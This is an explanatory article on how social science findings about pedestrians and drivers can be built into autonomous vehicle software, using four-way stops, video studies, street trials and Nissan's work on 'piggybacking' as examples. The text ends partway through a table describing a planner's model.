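# Integrating social science into autonomous vehicle design: obstacles, methods and what has been tried

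## How self-driving cars are built and why traffic is social

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that drives itself. The best-known examples are robotaxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reported in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla started a smaller service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat.

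Self-driving cars share the street with people who walk, cycle and drive, and much of city driving involves working out with strangers who goes first. Sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists have studied for decades how people do this, and they mostly report their findings as descriptions of particular encounters. Integrating social science into AV design means turning those descriptions into the specifications, training data and pass marks that developers work with.

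A four-way stop, a North American crossroads with a stop sign on every approach, shows both sides of the problem. Suppose an AV drives up to one. A human-driven car is slowing on the road to its right, and a woman is standing at the kerb beside the crosswalk the AV has to cross.

### The driving software, stage by stage

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which the software is a chain of separate modules. The first module, perception, turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. For example, the list might contain a car twenty metres away and slowing, and a pedestrian standing still. A detailed stored map usually helps the vehicle work out its own position.

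Prediction then forecasts where each of those objects will go over the next several seconds. The other driver may stop and wait, or barely stop and go first. The woman may step out or stay put. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the AV's next path and speed. The AV may hold at the line, creep forward or cross. Control converts the chosen path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The whole chain keeps repeating as the scene changes.

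Engineers like this division because each module has a clear job and its failures are fairly easy to trace. The weak points are where one module passes information to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a prediction module can produce forecasts the planner cannot use, and that a planner may work from abstractions that have lost information the sensors picked up. This matters a good deal for social behaviour. If a pedestrian has just looked up from her phone and turned towards the road, but perception passes on only "pedestrian, standing", the planner cannot respond to what she did, however well it was designed to be polite.

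### Rules and learned behaviour

Developers can build these stages by writing rules or by training a model on examples. One example of a rule is a feature Tesla released in October 2020, which let some of its cars roll slowly through an empty all-way stop, as many human drivers do. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for the feature to operate: the owner had switched it on, the car was approaching an all-way stop, the car was travelling under 5.6 mph, the software detected no relevant moving cars, it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the feature on 53,822 vehicles, although it knew of no collisions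 the feature had caused.

Anyone can read that rule, dispute a single condition or delete them all, but a learned driving system has no such list of conditions. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common method for training one in two phases. In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the model then tries out actions, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for outcomes the developers want, such as wider safety margins, smoother speed changes and fewer human interventions.

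Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that models trained in the imitation phase learn the unwritten conventions of human driving, including how people merge and yield. That is plausible for everyday situations, where examples are plentiful. They concede that imitation works less well for rare situations and that it also reproduces human biases. Imitation alone cannot separate useful conventions from bad habits, so a model that learns from drivers who roll through stop signs will tend to do the same unless someone filters the data or penalises the behaviour.

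Learned driving systems now dominate, but developers disagree about what should surround the neural network. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the end-to-end approach, in which developers train one system from sensor input to driving output, an emerging "dominant commercial strategy", and date the decisive turn to 2024 and 2025. Version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a neural network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places Tesla, Wayve and Waabi in the end-to-end camp. Waymo has also moved from many specialised models to a few large ones, but it adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants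 others to adopt favour a company with its head start.

The term "end-to-end" is used loosely. Guan and colleagues show that many such systems keep internal representations of objects, maps and likely movements, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes designs in which perception, prediction and planning remain parts of one network that developers train towards a shared goal. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned component that both predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the vehicle. The software still has to perceive, predict and plan, but these tasks no longer reliably correspond to places in the code where an engineer can write in a finding about pedestrians.

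### What traffic law leaves open

The law does not fully settle who goes first at an intersection. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield to a vehicle that has already entered the intersection. If two vehicles enter an all-way stop from different roads "at the same time", the driver on the left must yield to the one on the right. Section 21802, which covers the ordinary duty to yield after a stop sign, does not apply where every approach has a stop sign.

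Neither section explains how to tell who was first. Drivers learn that from handbooks, and the handbooks differ. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives the right of way to the vehicle that arrives first, while Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, from Canada, gives it to the vehicle that stops first. If a human driver reaches the line just before the AV but keeps rolling, and the AV then arrives and stops immediately, the human has the right of way under the California rule but the AV has it under the Manitoba rule. A programmer must also decide whether a car has arrived when its bumper reaches the line or when its wheels stop, and how many tenths of a second make a tie. The other driver is judging the same thing by eye, with her own tolerance. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so the tie-break produces no order.

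The woman at the kerb is a harder case. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian who is "crossing the roadway" in a crosswalk, and she is not crossing yet. Manitoba's handbook extends the courtesy to pedestrians "wanting to cross", so the driver has to work out whether she wants to. According to California's handbook, a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross, and a blind person who pulls in their cane and steps away from the intersection usually means that the driver may go. Drivers need to read posture to use these cues, and eye contact also requires a driver for the pedestrian to look at.

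Drivers also communicate by creeping forward. Manitoba's handbook instructs them to do this after they have stopped and let pedestrians go, to show that they intend to proceed. In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the human drivers to halt completely, and they kept inching forward (Richtel and Dougherty, *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, 2015, as quoted by Lange in *Google's driverless cars follow all the traffic rules perfectly*). By 2014 the company had changed the behaviour. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that fixed problems found in test drives, told Johnson that with a car that always yields, "everybody will just stomp on you all day", and that the cars now inched forward decisively when their turn came (*For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, 2014).

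Rolling forward after a full stop is thus a recommended signal, but Tesla had to switch off a feature that let its cars roll without stopping first. The two can look much alike from across the junction, where a driver who sees a car moving at walking pace cannot be sure whether it will stop for her. Stopping too rigidly also causes trouble. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of an AV that always waits three seconds at a stop sign and leaves everyone else wondering why it does not go. They are not asking AVs to break the law, but they argue that a vehicle has to understand the informal norms people drive by, because the law alone is not enough to predict what people will do or to specify how to cooperate with them.

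### Interaction, and two ways of communicating

"Interaction" needs a tighter definition than it has in everyday speech. Wang and colleagues adopt the one in *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), which says that two or more road users are interacting when an observer can interpret each one's behaviour as a response to the possibility that they intend to use the same piece of road at the same time in the near future. Traffic safety research had long used a narrower concept, the traffic conflict, in which road users will collide unless somebody changes course. The broader definition also covers two drivers braking for a four-way stop, who may never be on a collision course but are clearly working out who goes first.

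In an interaction, each party has to influence the other. If the AV waits for the woman but she is absorbed in her phone and never notices it, only the AV has adapted, so no interaction has taken place. It can be hard to tell from outside whether two road users are interacting. Markkula and colleagues describe a driver who passes a waiting pedestrian without slowing or looking. This may be an interaction if the driver saw the pedestrian and looked away on purpose to show that the car would not yield, but not if the driver never saw the pedestrian. Recordings of positions and speeds, which make up much of the data developers have, would look the same in both cases.

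Markkula and colleagues also distinguish implicit from explicit communication. Implicit communication is behaviour that changes a road user's own movement or perception while also signalling something to others or requesting something of them, such as slowing early to let someone cross. Explicit communication, such as a horn, a wave or an indicator light, only signals or requests. Researchers in the University of Leeds' *interACT* project watched road users in the UK, Germany and Greece and found that they rarely used explicit communication.

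Implicit signals are ambiguous because the same movements also serve practical purposes. A driver who edges into a junction may be claiming a turn or only trying to see past a parked van. People often work out which by looking at the driver's head and eyes. An AV's sensors do not visibly point at anything, so it can communicate implicitly only through how it moves. Some designers try to make up for this with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), meaning lights, displays or sounds on the outside of the vehicle.

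### The disciplines

Researchers from several traditions study different aspects of these encounters. Ethnographers observe, record and talk with people in their own settings. At a given crossroads, they might learn that regular users wave cyclists through regardless of who came first. Interaction analysts go through video of a single encounter moment by moment to see how each movement responds to the last and prompts the next. Traffic psychologists focus more on the individual, studying how age, expectation or distraction affects what a driver notices and decides. Human factors researchers study how people and technical systems work together, often through experiments, such as testing whether pedestrians understand a particular way of braking.

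These traditions also differ over why people behave as they do. Wang and colleagues define social interaction as an exchange in which each party seeks to maximise benefits and minimise costs, which is close to game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. The sociologist Erving Goffman accepted that people can act strategically in this way, but held that they also follow small rituals of courtesy whose meaning depends on how those present understand the situation. Markkula and colleagues treat the two views as complementary, but the first is easier to program, because a planner can represent a cost as a number and it is much less obvious how to represent a ritual.

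### Where a finding can enter development

There are seven main points at which a finding about road users can change an AV. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Entry point | What developers produce there | Possible change at the four-way stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Statements of what the vehicle must do | After a full stop, move off promptly when it is the AV's turn |
| Data labels | Categories attached to recorded scenes | Replace "standing" with "facing the road", "on phone" or "stepping back" |
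| Prediction model | Forecasts of what others will do | Treat a car still rolling at the line as likely to go first |
| Planner objective | The score that ranks possible paths | Penalise creeping while a pedestrian has a foot on the road |
| External signal | Lights, displays or sounds | Show a yielding light only if it adds something to early braking |
| Test | Scenarios and pass marks | Include human drivers who never quite stop |
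| Release decision | Criteria for putting a version on public roads | Count blocked or confused road users as well as crashes |

The shift to learned driving has changed how much each of these points matters. Engineers could add a social science finding to a rule-based planner as one more condition in a list like Tesla's. In a learned planner, the finding has to enter mostly through the training examples, labels and reward, or through checks and tests outside the model. Guan and colleagues list human raters' preferences between driving manoeuvres as a source of training signal, which gives human judgement a fairly direct influence on the model.

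Testing also depends on social knowledge. Waymo says that replaying recorded traffic is not enough because the recorded cars do not react to the AV, so it tests in simulations where the surrounding traffic does. Those reactions come from a model of how people behave. If the simulated drivers at a four-way stop always stopped fully and waited their turn, the software that got stuck in 2009 would pass.

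After deployment, the cycle starts again. Waymo runs an automated "Critic" that searches its driving records for undesirable behaviour, and it also uses feedback from riders and communities to find problems. Waymo says the Critic judges safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, but does not mention whether a pedestrian at the kerb understood what the car was about to do.

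A new version goes onto the road only after a safety review, and Waymo (2025) has published the criteria it uses to decide when a system is safe enough. A team that wanted similar criteria for social behaviour would have less research to draw on. In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) reviewed research on driving that meets other road users' expectations, including local and informal ones. They found that this research is still limited, particularly on how driving norms and implicit communication vary between cultures.

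## Observing how road users deal with one another

People are bad at explaining how they drive. A driver who has just let someone merge probably won't know which movement settled who would go first, because she acted without thinking. Researchers who study informal driving norms therefore often film traffic and analyze the recordings. Many of them come from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods people use to make their actions understandable to others. They borrow much of their technique from conversation analysis, which Harvey Sacks founded to study talk turn by turn, and apply it to the movements of people and vehicles.

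### Collecting the material

Researchers need a site where the kind of encounter they want to understand takes place. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport because travellers there meet a robot once, in passing, and must rely on ordinary expectations about how things move. Although an airport hall differs from a street, the paper explains its method unusually fully, and Brown and Broth had earlier used the method to study self-driving cars. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), researchers spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, a crowded business centre and a mixed area of homes and shops. Using two districts helps because behaviour that appears in only one may be local.

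Camera position depends on how much of the scene the researchers can see at once. In a long hallway at the airport, they walked close to the robot with two handheld cameras, but in an open hall they could stand still. For one session they also mounted a 360-degree camera on the robot. Hannah Pelikan has filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding them over a long period, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a guide to walking alongside street robots, raises questions that every such study has to settle: which pedestrians to watch, whether to blend in as one of them, and how far from the robot the scene extends, since a tight shot of the vehicle will miss a cyclist who slowed down thirty metres back to avoid it.

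Researchers also interview people on site. The airport team interviewed the head of the cleaning unit and two cleaners, and the Seoul team interviewed robot operators and staff at 15 businesses. Interviews can help researchers learn things they can't tell from video, such as why a robot is out at a given hour. At the airport, the cleaners preferred to run the robots at night and took manual control when one got too close to people.

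Asking every passer-by for consent is impractical. The airport team had permission from the airport authority, wore signs saying they were recording for research, turned the cameras away from anyone who looked uncomfortable, and blurred faces afterwards. They accept that observers are never completely unobtrusive.

Most of the footage is never analysed closely. From six hours of video, Brown and colleagues picked forty excerpts in which something went wrong, went especially smoothly, or seemed particularly typical or unusual. They discussed these in group sessions, where colleagues could check each interpretation against the same few seconds of video. They then transcribed 22 clips, each between ten seconds and a minute long.

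### Working out what a movement meant

A transcript of traffic records who moved and when. For an imaginary encounter at a four-way stop, it might look like this:

| Time | Human driver on the right | AV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | Stops at the line | Still approaching |
| 1.5 s | Starts forward | Stops at the line |
| 2.0 s | Still moving | Starts forward |
| 2.8 s | Brakes | Still moving |
| 3.3 s | Stationary | Brakes |

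The driver stops first and then claims her turn. When she brakes at 2.8 seconds, the AV has already started, so she appears to treat its movement as a competing claim to go first. If she had braked at 1.8 seconds, before the AV moved, her braking would look like an offer to let it go first, and the AV's start like an acceptance. The analyst cannot see what she was thinking, but her response is evidence of how she interpreted the AV's movement.

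Ryave and Schenkein (1974), in *Notes on the art of walking*, examined how companions on a pavement walk so that others see them as together, and how others recognise that they are. Part of the evidence is that pedestrians avoid walking through a group. A person who detours around two friends when there is room to pass between them shows that she sees them as a unit. People may see an adult and a child as a pair even when they are some way apart, so distance alone does not determine who is seen as together.

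Software that handles each pedestrian separately can misjudge people who are walking together. *Social aspects of collision avoidance* (2023) explains that models borrowed from mechanics usually add up the separate effects of each object on a moving body. If two people are talking as they walk side by side, such a model can treat the gap between them as the best route, although a human pedestrian may well refuse to take it.

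At a café, one of the airport robots similarly headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue, and they stepped apart to let it through. The robot then stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person made even more room, but the robot eventually turned and went around the queue, where a third person had to get out of its way. The people in the queue had treated its approach as a request to pass and twice agreed, but the robot's movements did not fit their response.

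### The Halting Problem

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen's *The Halting problem* (2023) applied the method to self-driving cars. Companies kept most of their performance data secret, so the researchers analysed 18 hours of YouTube footage from 70 videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). Enthusiasts had filmed the drives from inside Waymo and Tesla cars. The researchers concentrated on yielding and examined sequences in depth rather than surveying everything the cars did. They also drew on the team's experience of designing self-driving cars at Nissan.

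In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. Instead, it stops right beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. A passenger rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

Each of the family's actions makes sense when taken in order. They treat the car's slowing as an offer to let them cross, which they decline by waving. When the car stops anyway and stays still, they treat this as a renewed offer and accept it. The car then moves, in effect withdrawing the offer when it is most dangerous to do so.

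The cars also failed to go when other drivers yielded to them. An AV would seem to wait for another car, then start just as the other car did, so it was unclear whose turn it was. The researchers' "halting problem" is partly that AVs stop too often and partly that other people cannot tell why they have stopped. A stationary AV may be yielding, waiting for something else, or stuck, and people should walk in front of it only if it is yielding to them.

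*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how road users combine five basic elements of movement (gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping) to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency or preferences. The elements come from video of ordinary traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. Stopping means little by itself. For example, a car that slows early and stops well short of a family at the kerb leaves them a gap to walk into, whereas one that stops beside them after they have waved it on makes a much less obvious offer.

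### What observers have seen more recently

The 2023 conclusion that self-driving cars could not understand social interaction in traffic applies to software that companies have since replaced. Newer observations are more mixed. Stockholm University reports that Brown has since filmed self-driving systems in the United States, and that they still have trouble at four-way stops. They pull up, wait a long time, and sometimes set off at the same time as another car and have to stop again.

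In San Francisco, however, Waymo's cars have become much pushier, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). One resident with almost 3,000 minutes of Waymo rides had until recently avoided the cars for trips downtown because they were not agile enough. The article also describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that accelerated alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn.

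An interaction analyst would want to see the next few seconds of that last encounter. If drivers on the cross street had to brake, the Waymo had pushed in. If they were already waiting for the neighbouring car, the Waymo did not delay them by crossing beside it, and may have helped clear the junction sooner.

More assertive driving has not ended the complaints about hesitation. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), readers still described cars freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles. But the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him at one marked crosswalk within a week. Waymo's cars can be too timid or too forward depending on the place, so making them more assertive everywhere would not solve the problem.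 Pelikan argues that a vehicle should be able to take the opportunity quickly when people make room for it, because interaction has no "time-out mode" and stopping to resolve uncertainty creates new uncertainty for everyone else.

Researchers need to interpret smooth encounters just as carefully. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, found that the people around delivery robots effectively let them pass, often while barely seeming to notice them. At the airport, a robot stopped and then set off into the new path of a mother and child, and the mother had to pull her child along almost at a run to get past it. Neither case would appear in a collision log, although people did the work of avoiding a collision.

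### Street trials

Companies and governments also run trials on public streets, partly so that vehicles can meet ordinary road users. In *Co-existence or displacement*, Marres (2020) asks whether such trials test society as well as technology. She and her colleagues visited government-funded trials in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry between 2016 and 2018. The lead engineer of the London trial had said the aim was for driverless vehicles to "learn how to get along with city transport".

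Marres found that street trials mostly kept the vehicles apart from other road users. Organisers in Coventry fenced off a stretch of road. In Milton Keynes, a marshal asked her to get out of the way of a driverless pod, and when she asked about its pedestrian detection, he explained that it was carrying notable guests. The shuttle in the Greenwich trial in London had its own marked route, with a high fence along part of it and extensive CCTV, and apparently did not run when there were too many people. Cyclists there complained that it had taken over their lane. Marres uses the term "displacement" for cases like these, where the vehicle gets through because other people have moved or stayed away.

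She accepts that many of these precautions made technical sense for immature vehicles. Her deeper objection is that the trials treated getting along as an ability of the individual car, which had to detect people and respond correctly. She argues that getting along is a relation between road users, who may differ in what they know and need. At a demonstration of a system that sends cars a digital warning of an approaching emergency vehicle, she asked how drivers could coordinate if they did not know who else had received the warning. After a pause, the demonstrator said the developers assumed the system would become mandatory for all cars.

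In Marres's view, the trials exposed social consequences, such as who loses space to the new vehicles, even though they were not designed to test society. She wants researchers to redesign them to investigate these consequences. In 2016 her team tried a version of the idea in a driving simulator at the University of Warwick. They collected concerns about driverless cars from 662 tweets, then asked engineers, designers, social researchers and policymakers to attach these concerns to objects in the simulator. Somebody put a cardboard old lady in the back seat and suggested that a dashboard label announcing her presence would be stigmatising. The exercise brought out concerns that an obstacle-detection test would miss, but nobody had to share a road, so it gives only limited guidance on redesigning street trials.

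The criticism about fences and marshals also applies less now, because robotaxis drive without marshals to move people aside, among people who never signed up for a trial. This makes her question about who adapts to whom more important.

In *Breaking Ground*, Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller followed Marres's suggestion that researchers use street testing to study social questions. They studied the people running a delivery vehicle trial in Bern for the Swiss parcel company Planzer and the start-up LOXO. The researchers visited in June and October 2024, filmed, and rode along on two test drives to a delivery hub about two kilometres from the depot. A LOXO co-founder in the vehicle stayed on the phone to a developer in Fribourg throughout the drives, for more than 40 minutes.

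On the first trip, the developer in Fribourg practised teleoperation, driving the vehicle remotely using its cameras and sensors. The co-founder called this "a bit scary", because a remote driver may feel that the vehicle is going 15 to 20 km/h faster than it is. Teleoperators have sensor data that an ordinary driver lacks, but they do not feel the vehicle move. The developer was a skilled teleoperator, but this was only his second time with this vehicle on this road, and he said he did not feel very confident. LOXO intended teleoperation mainly for stops and low speeds.

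The second trip tested a new way of regulating speed. At the time, the vehicle set its speed by rules. Another developer was working on an algorithm that would adjust speed continuously to the surroundings, and he collected video and sensor data to see what speed it would suggest at each moment. It did not matter to him whether a person or the software was driving. He could inspect the data later, whereas the teleoperator had to rebuild a sense of movement from a screen.

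Mlynář and colleagues see both jobs as attempts to represent digitally what a driver feels in her body. This view helps identify what might get lost. For example, a record of speeds could show that the vehicle slowed near a cyclist, but not whether the slowing felt abrupt to anyone. The evidence is slight, though. It comes from two visits to one project, and the figure for the speed illusion is one person's estimate rather than a measurement. If other teleoperators experience the illusion too, they may drive more slowly than they intend, and people nearby would have to interpret the slow driving.

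### How far a case can go

Close analysis of a clip can show that a practice exists and how it works. The clip of the family at the kerb is enough to prove that an AV could stop for people, wait, and then start moving as they stepped out. It also shows the order of actions that led to the near miss, which a count of near misses would not.

Seventy YouTube videos cannot show how often this happens, because people choose what to film and upload, and the bias can run in either direction. VICE's *Tesla's Beta Self-Driving Software Sure Seems Heavy on the Beta* describes a genre of Tesla test videos, some edited to flatter the system and others to make it look worse. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* (2026) notes that clips of AV blunders still often go viral. AI-generated video adds another difficulty. *Animal Interaction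 with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) excluded company promotions and kept 39 of the 60 YouTube videos found, but left out TikTok altogether, partly because AI-generated clips of things like cats driving cars dominated the results.

To estimate how often something happens, researchers also need to count the uneventful encounters. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of people helping a robot that signalled uncertainty, used a camera placed about five metres away and measured foot traffic. During one round, six people helped in three hours on a sidewalk with about 7 passers-by a minute, and four helped in two and a half hours on a path with about 28 a minute. Roughly one passer-by in 220 helped at the first site and one in 1,000 at the second, a difference that would not be visible in a collection of clips showing only the people who helped. Following one vehicle for a long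 time, as Zheng (2026) did in Australia for *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days*, also helps to separate recurring mistakes from freak events.

It is even harder to establish why a car behaved as it did. The University of Copenhagen quotes Brown as saying that the car at the kerb drove on because it did not understand the family's signals. That fits the footage, but the perception system may also have missed the wave, the software may have detected it but not used it, or a timer may have run out just as the family moved. Only the car's internal records would make it possible to tell these explanations apart. In Tesla videos, the person in the driver's seat can also intervene, which makes the cause harder to identify.

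Field experiments can test the causes of human behavior. In *Invisible Walls*, researchers placed actors in busy pathways and varied five visible signs that they were interacting. Across four experiments with 4,911 pedestrians, people tended to avoid walking between actors who seemed to be engaged with each other. Ryave and Schenkein had inferred a similar sensitivity from watching people walk, but because the experimenters controlled the signs, they could show that the signs changed where people went.

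Companies can fairly object that a few bad clips are weak evidence of overall performance. Responding to complaints about stopped cars in San Francisco, a Waymo spokesperson told Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) that such events were infrequent for the miles its cars had driven, although the team still evaluated them. But rarity is a weaker defence for an AV than for a human driver, because cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions recur, while a person who ignores someone at a crosswalk may just be distracted. Fowler's dozen Waymos are good evidence that the software handled that crosswalk badly, though they are not enough to estimate a failure rate for the city or even for other crosswalks. An engineer could start looking for the fault without a citywide count.

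## Turning street observations into software at Nissan

After spotting a fault on video, researchers still have to tell programmers what the car should do instead. The best-documented attempt to do this took place at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, which opened in 2013 to develop software for city driving. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016), who took part in the work, describe it in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*. Erik Vinkhuyzen specialises in video studies of people and technology, and Melissa Cefkin is an anthropologist. Nissan expected them to produce results that engineers could turn into algorithms.

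### Why Nissan hired social scientists

The centre's founding director, Maarten Sierhuis, came from NASA and had long worked with anthropologists and sociologists, as Cefkin explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *ADAS Meets Anthropology*. He thought dealing with other road users would be a central difficulty for AVs in cities. He first contracted the anthropologist Brigitte Jordan, who helped run a student project described in the University of North Texas' *The Social Life of the Car Final Report*. He then built a small group of social scientists. Cefkin joined in March 2015, according to the Renault-Nissan Alliance.

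Sierhuis wanted "socially acceptable" driving, by which he meant that the car should fit into traffic without disrupting it. It should not push in or yield endlessly, and other people should have no particular reason to notice it. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin note that the phrase could also refer to what car buyers want, or to benefits such as better transport for disabled people, but their group did not focus on either.

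The group worked on the core driving software, well before anyone was planning a particular car model. Cefkin told WardsAuto that she knew of no similar group at another carmaker or supplier. Working this early gave the social scientists a chance to influence what the software could recognise. It also meant that a written report on how people drive would not be enough.

### What they recorded

The researchers set up stationary cameras at city intersections and stopped people nearby to ask about the encounters they had just had. They also went on "travel-alongs", riding or walking with people on their usual routes and later watching video of the trip with them. McLaughlin, in *Designing Autonomous Vehicles with Anthropology*, describes filming these trips with several synchronised portable cameras. For comparison, the group briefly visited São Paulo and collected recordings from cyclists there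 and in Amsterdam.

Pedestrians often say in interviews that they always make eye contact with drivers, but Cefkin told WardsAuto that video observation suggests otherwise. When a car starts to slow, they assume it is slowing because the driver has seen them. A programmer who relied on the interviews would have the car look for faces turned towards it, but the video suggests that it should check whether people step out once it slows.

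The group analysed this material on its own terms before adapting it for the engineers, because Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin wanted to avoid inheriting the engineers' assumptions about what mattered in traffic. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that many findings were expressed in concepts the software could not represent.

### What the engineers asked for

The engineers wanted state-transition diagrams. Such a diagram lists the conditions a road user can be in, such as "waiting" or "crossing", and the events that move them from one to another. An imaginary version for a pedestrian might look like this:

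| Current state | What the software detects | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking along the pavement | Stops at the kerb, facing the road | Waiting |
| Waiting | Steps off the kerb, or the signal changes to "walk" | Crossing |
| Waiting | Turns and walks away along the kerb | Walking along the pavement |
| Crossing | Reaches the far kerb | Walking along the pavement |

Engineers can attach an action to each state in a diagram like this, such as yielding to anyone who is crossing, and can test each line separately. Researchers still use the approach. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) compared a finite-state machine, the software form of such a diagram, with three probabilistic planners.

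The engineers at Nissan asked the social scientists, as the laboratory's experts on human behaviour, for diagrams of road users' intentions. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin accepted that the software needed something of the kind, but they found the diagrams extremely difficult to produce and felt that even a finished one lost something essential about social behaviour.

### Three street scenes that did not fit

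In San Francisco, the group filmed a man waiting among several people for a pedestrian signal. Another man crossed early, and the first man followed before the signal changed. The diagram above would keep him in "waiting" until he stepped off the kerb, which might leave an approaching car little time to react. A human driver can see sooner that he is part of a group and may cross when someone else does.

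An engineer could add code for this, so that when one person steps out, the software predicts that others will follow. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin doubt that such fixes would help much, because a description based on posture, gaze and position may not fit the next person who does much the same thing slightly differently.

At another intersection, two women stepped into the street as if to cross. The one on the left slowed and looked left, her companion looked where she was pointing, and they stopped at the edge of the road. The driver who had been waiting for them then drove through. Under the diagram, the women still counted as crossing, so a car that yields to anyone crossing would have kept waiting while they worked out where to go.

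Sensors could have detected that the women had stopped. The driver also saw that they were together and had stopped to consult each other, so neither was likely to set off suddenly. In the 1970s, Ryave and Schenkein had studied this same ability to see people as a pair. Software that tracked the women as two separate pedestrians could not represent that they were together.

The third example is a picture taken through the front of a moving car in southern California. A woman takes a large step into the street from behind a parked car. Software that treats her only as a moving object may predict a collision. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin see her as the driver of the parked car, walking round it to the left front door, and a second woman on the pavement is presumably her passenger. The software would need to distinguish crossing the road from getting into a car, which depends on knowing where drivers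 sit.

Their interpretation could be wrong, and a careful driver would leave the woman plenty of room either way. But a driver who expects her to turn along the side of her car can slow down and pass with a wide gap, while software that predicts she will keep walking across the road may brake hard with another car close behind.

The engineers found examples like these compelling. It was much harder to tell them what to change in the software.

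### Piggybacking

The group had more success with a practice it called piggybacking. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin noticed that drivers at four-way stops quite often went before their turn when somebody else was already holding up the car that should have gone next, and that other people accepted this.

In one example, a red car crossing from south to north is blocking a blue car waiting on the east side. A yellow car on the north side arrived after the blue one but goes before it. The yellow car is going straight on, so it can safely pass the red car in the opposite direction, and the blue car could not have moved during that time anyway.

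Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin describe the practice in words and a picture. Written as explicit conditions, it comes to roughly this. An AV may go before its turn if:

1. it has stopped at its line;
2. one or more cars that arrived earlier are still waiting;
3. a road user who is already crossing is in the way of each of those cars;
4. the AV's own path is clear, including of the road user who is crossing.

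These conditions suited the software because they required only an order of arrival and a comparison of paths, and the car could already track the queue and recognise a clear path through the intersection. It did not have to work out whether two people were together or why somebody had stopped. The engineers also liked piggybacking because it was a visible way to address many people's worry that cautious robotic cars would hold up traffic.

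Other companies were working with the same categories. *Autonomous Vehicle Operation At Multi-stop Intersections* (Toyoda and Domeyer, 2017), a Toyota patent application filed in 2015, describes a car that determines when it and other vehicles arrive. Even tracking arrivals takes some engineering. *Precedence determination at multi-way stops* (Pendleton, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a patent held by the AV company Motional, describes comparing newly detected vehicle tracks with stale ones, presumably so that a car does not lose its place in the queue when another vehicle briefly hides it.

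### How piggybacking compares with Nissan's planner

A planner developed with Nissan's support shows how close the fit was. Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017), in *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, run a separate small decision model for each vehicle or pedestrian the AV meets at an intersection. The model for another car keeps track of six things:

| What the model tracks | Possible values |
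| --- | --- |
| The AV's location | Approaching, at the line, edged forward, inside the intersection, at its goal |
| How long the AV has been there | Short, long |
| The other car's location | Approaching, at the line, edged forward, inside the intersection, absent |
| How long the other car has been there | Short, long |
| Whether the other car is blocking | Yes, no |
| The other car's priority | Ahead of the AV, behind the AV |

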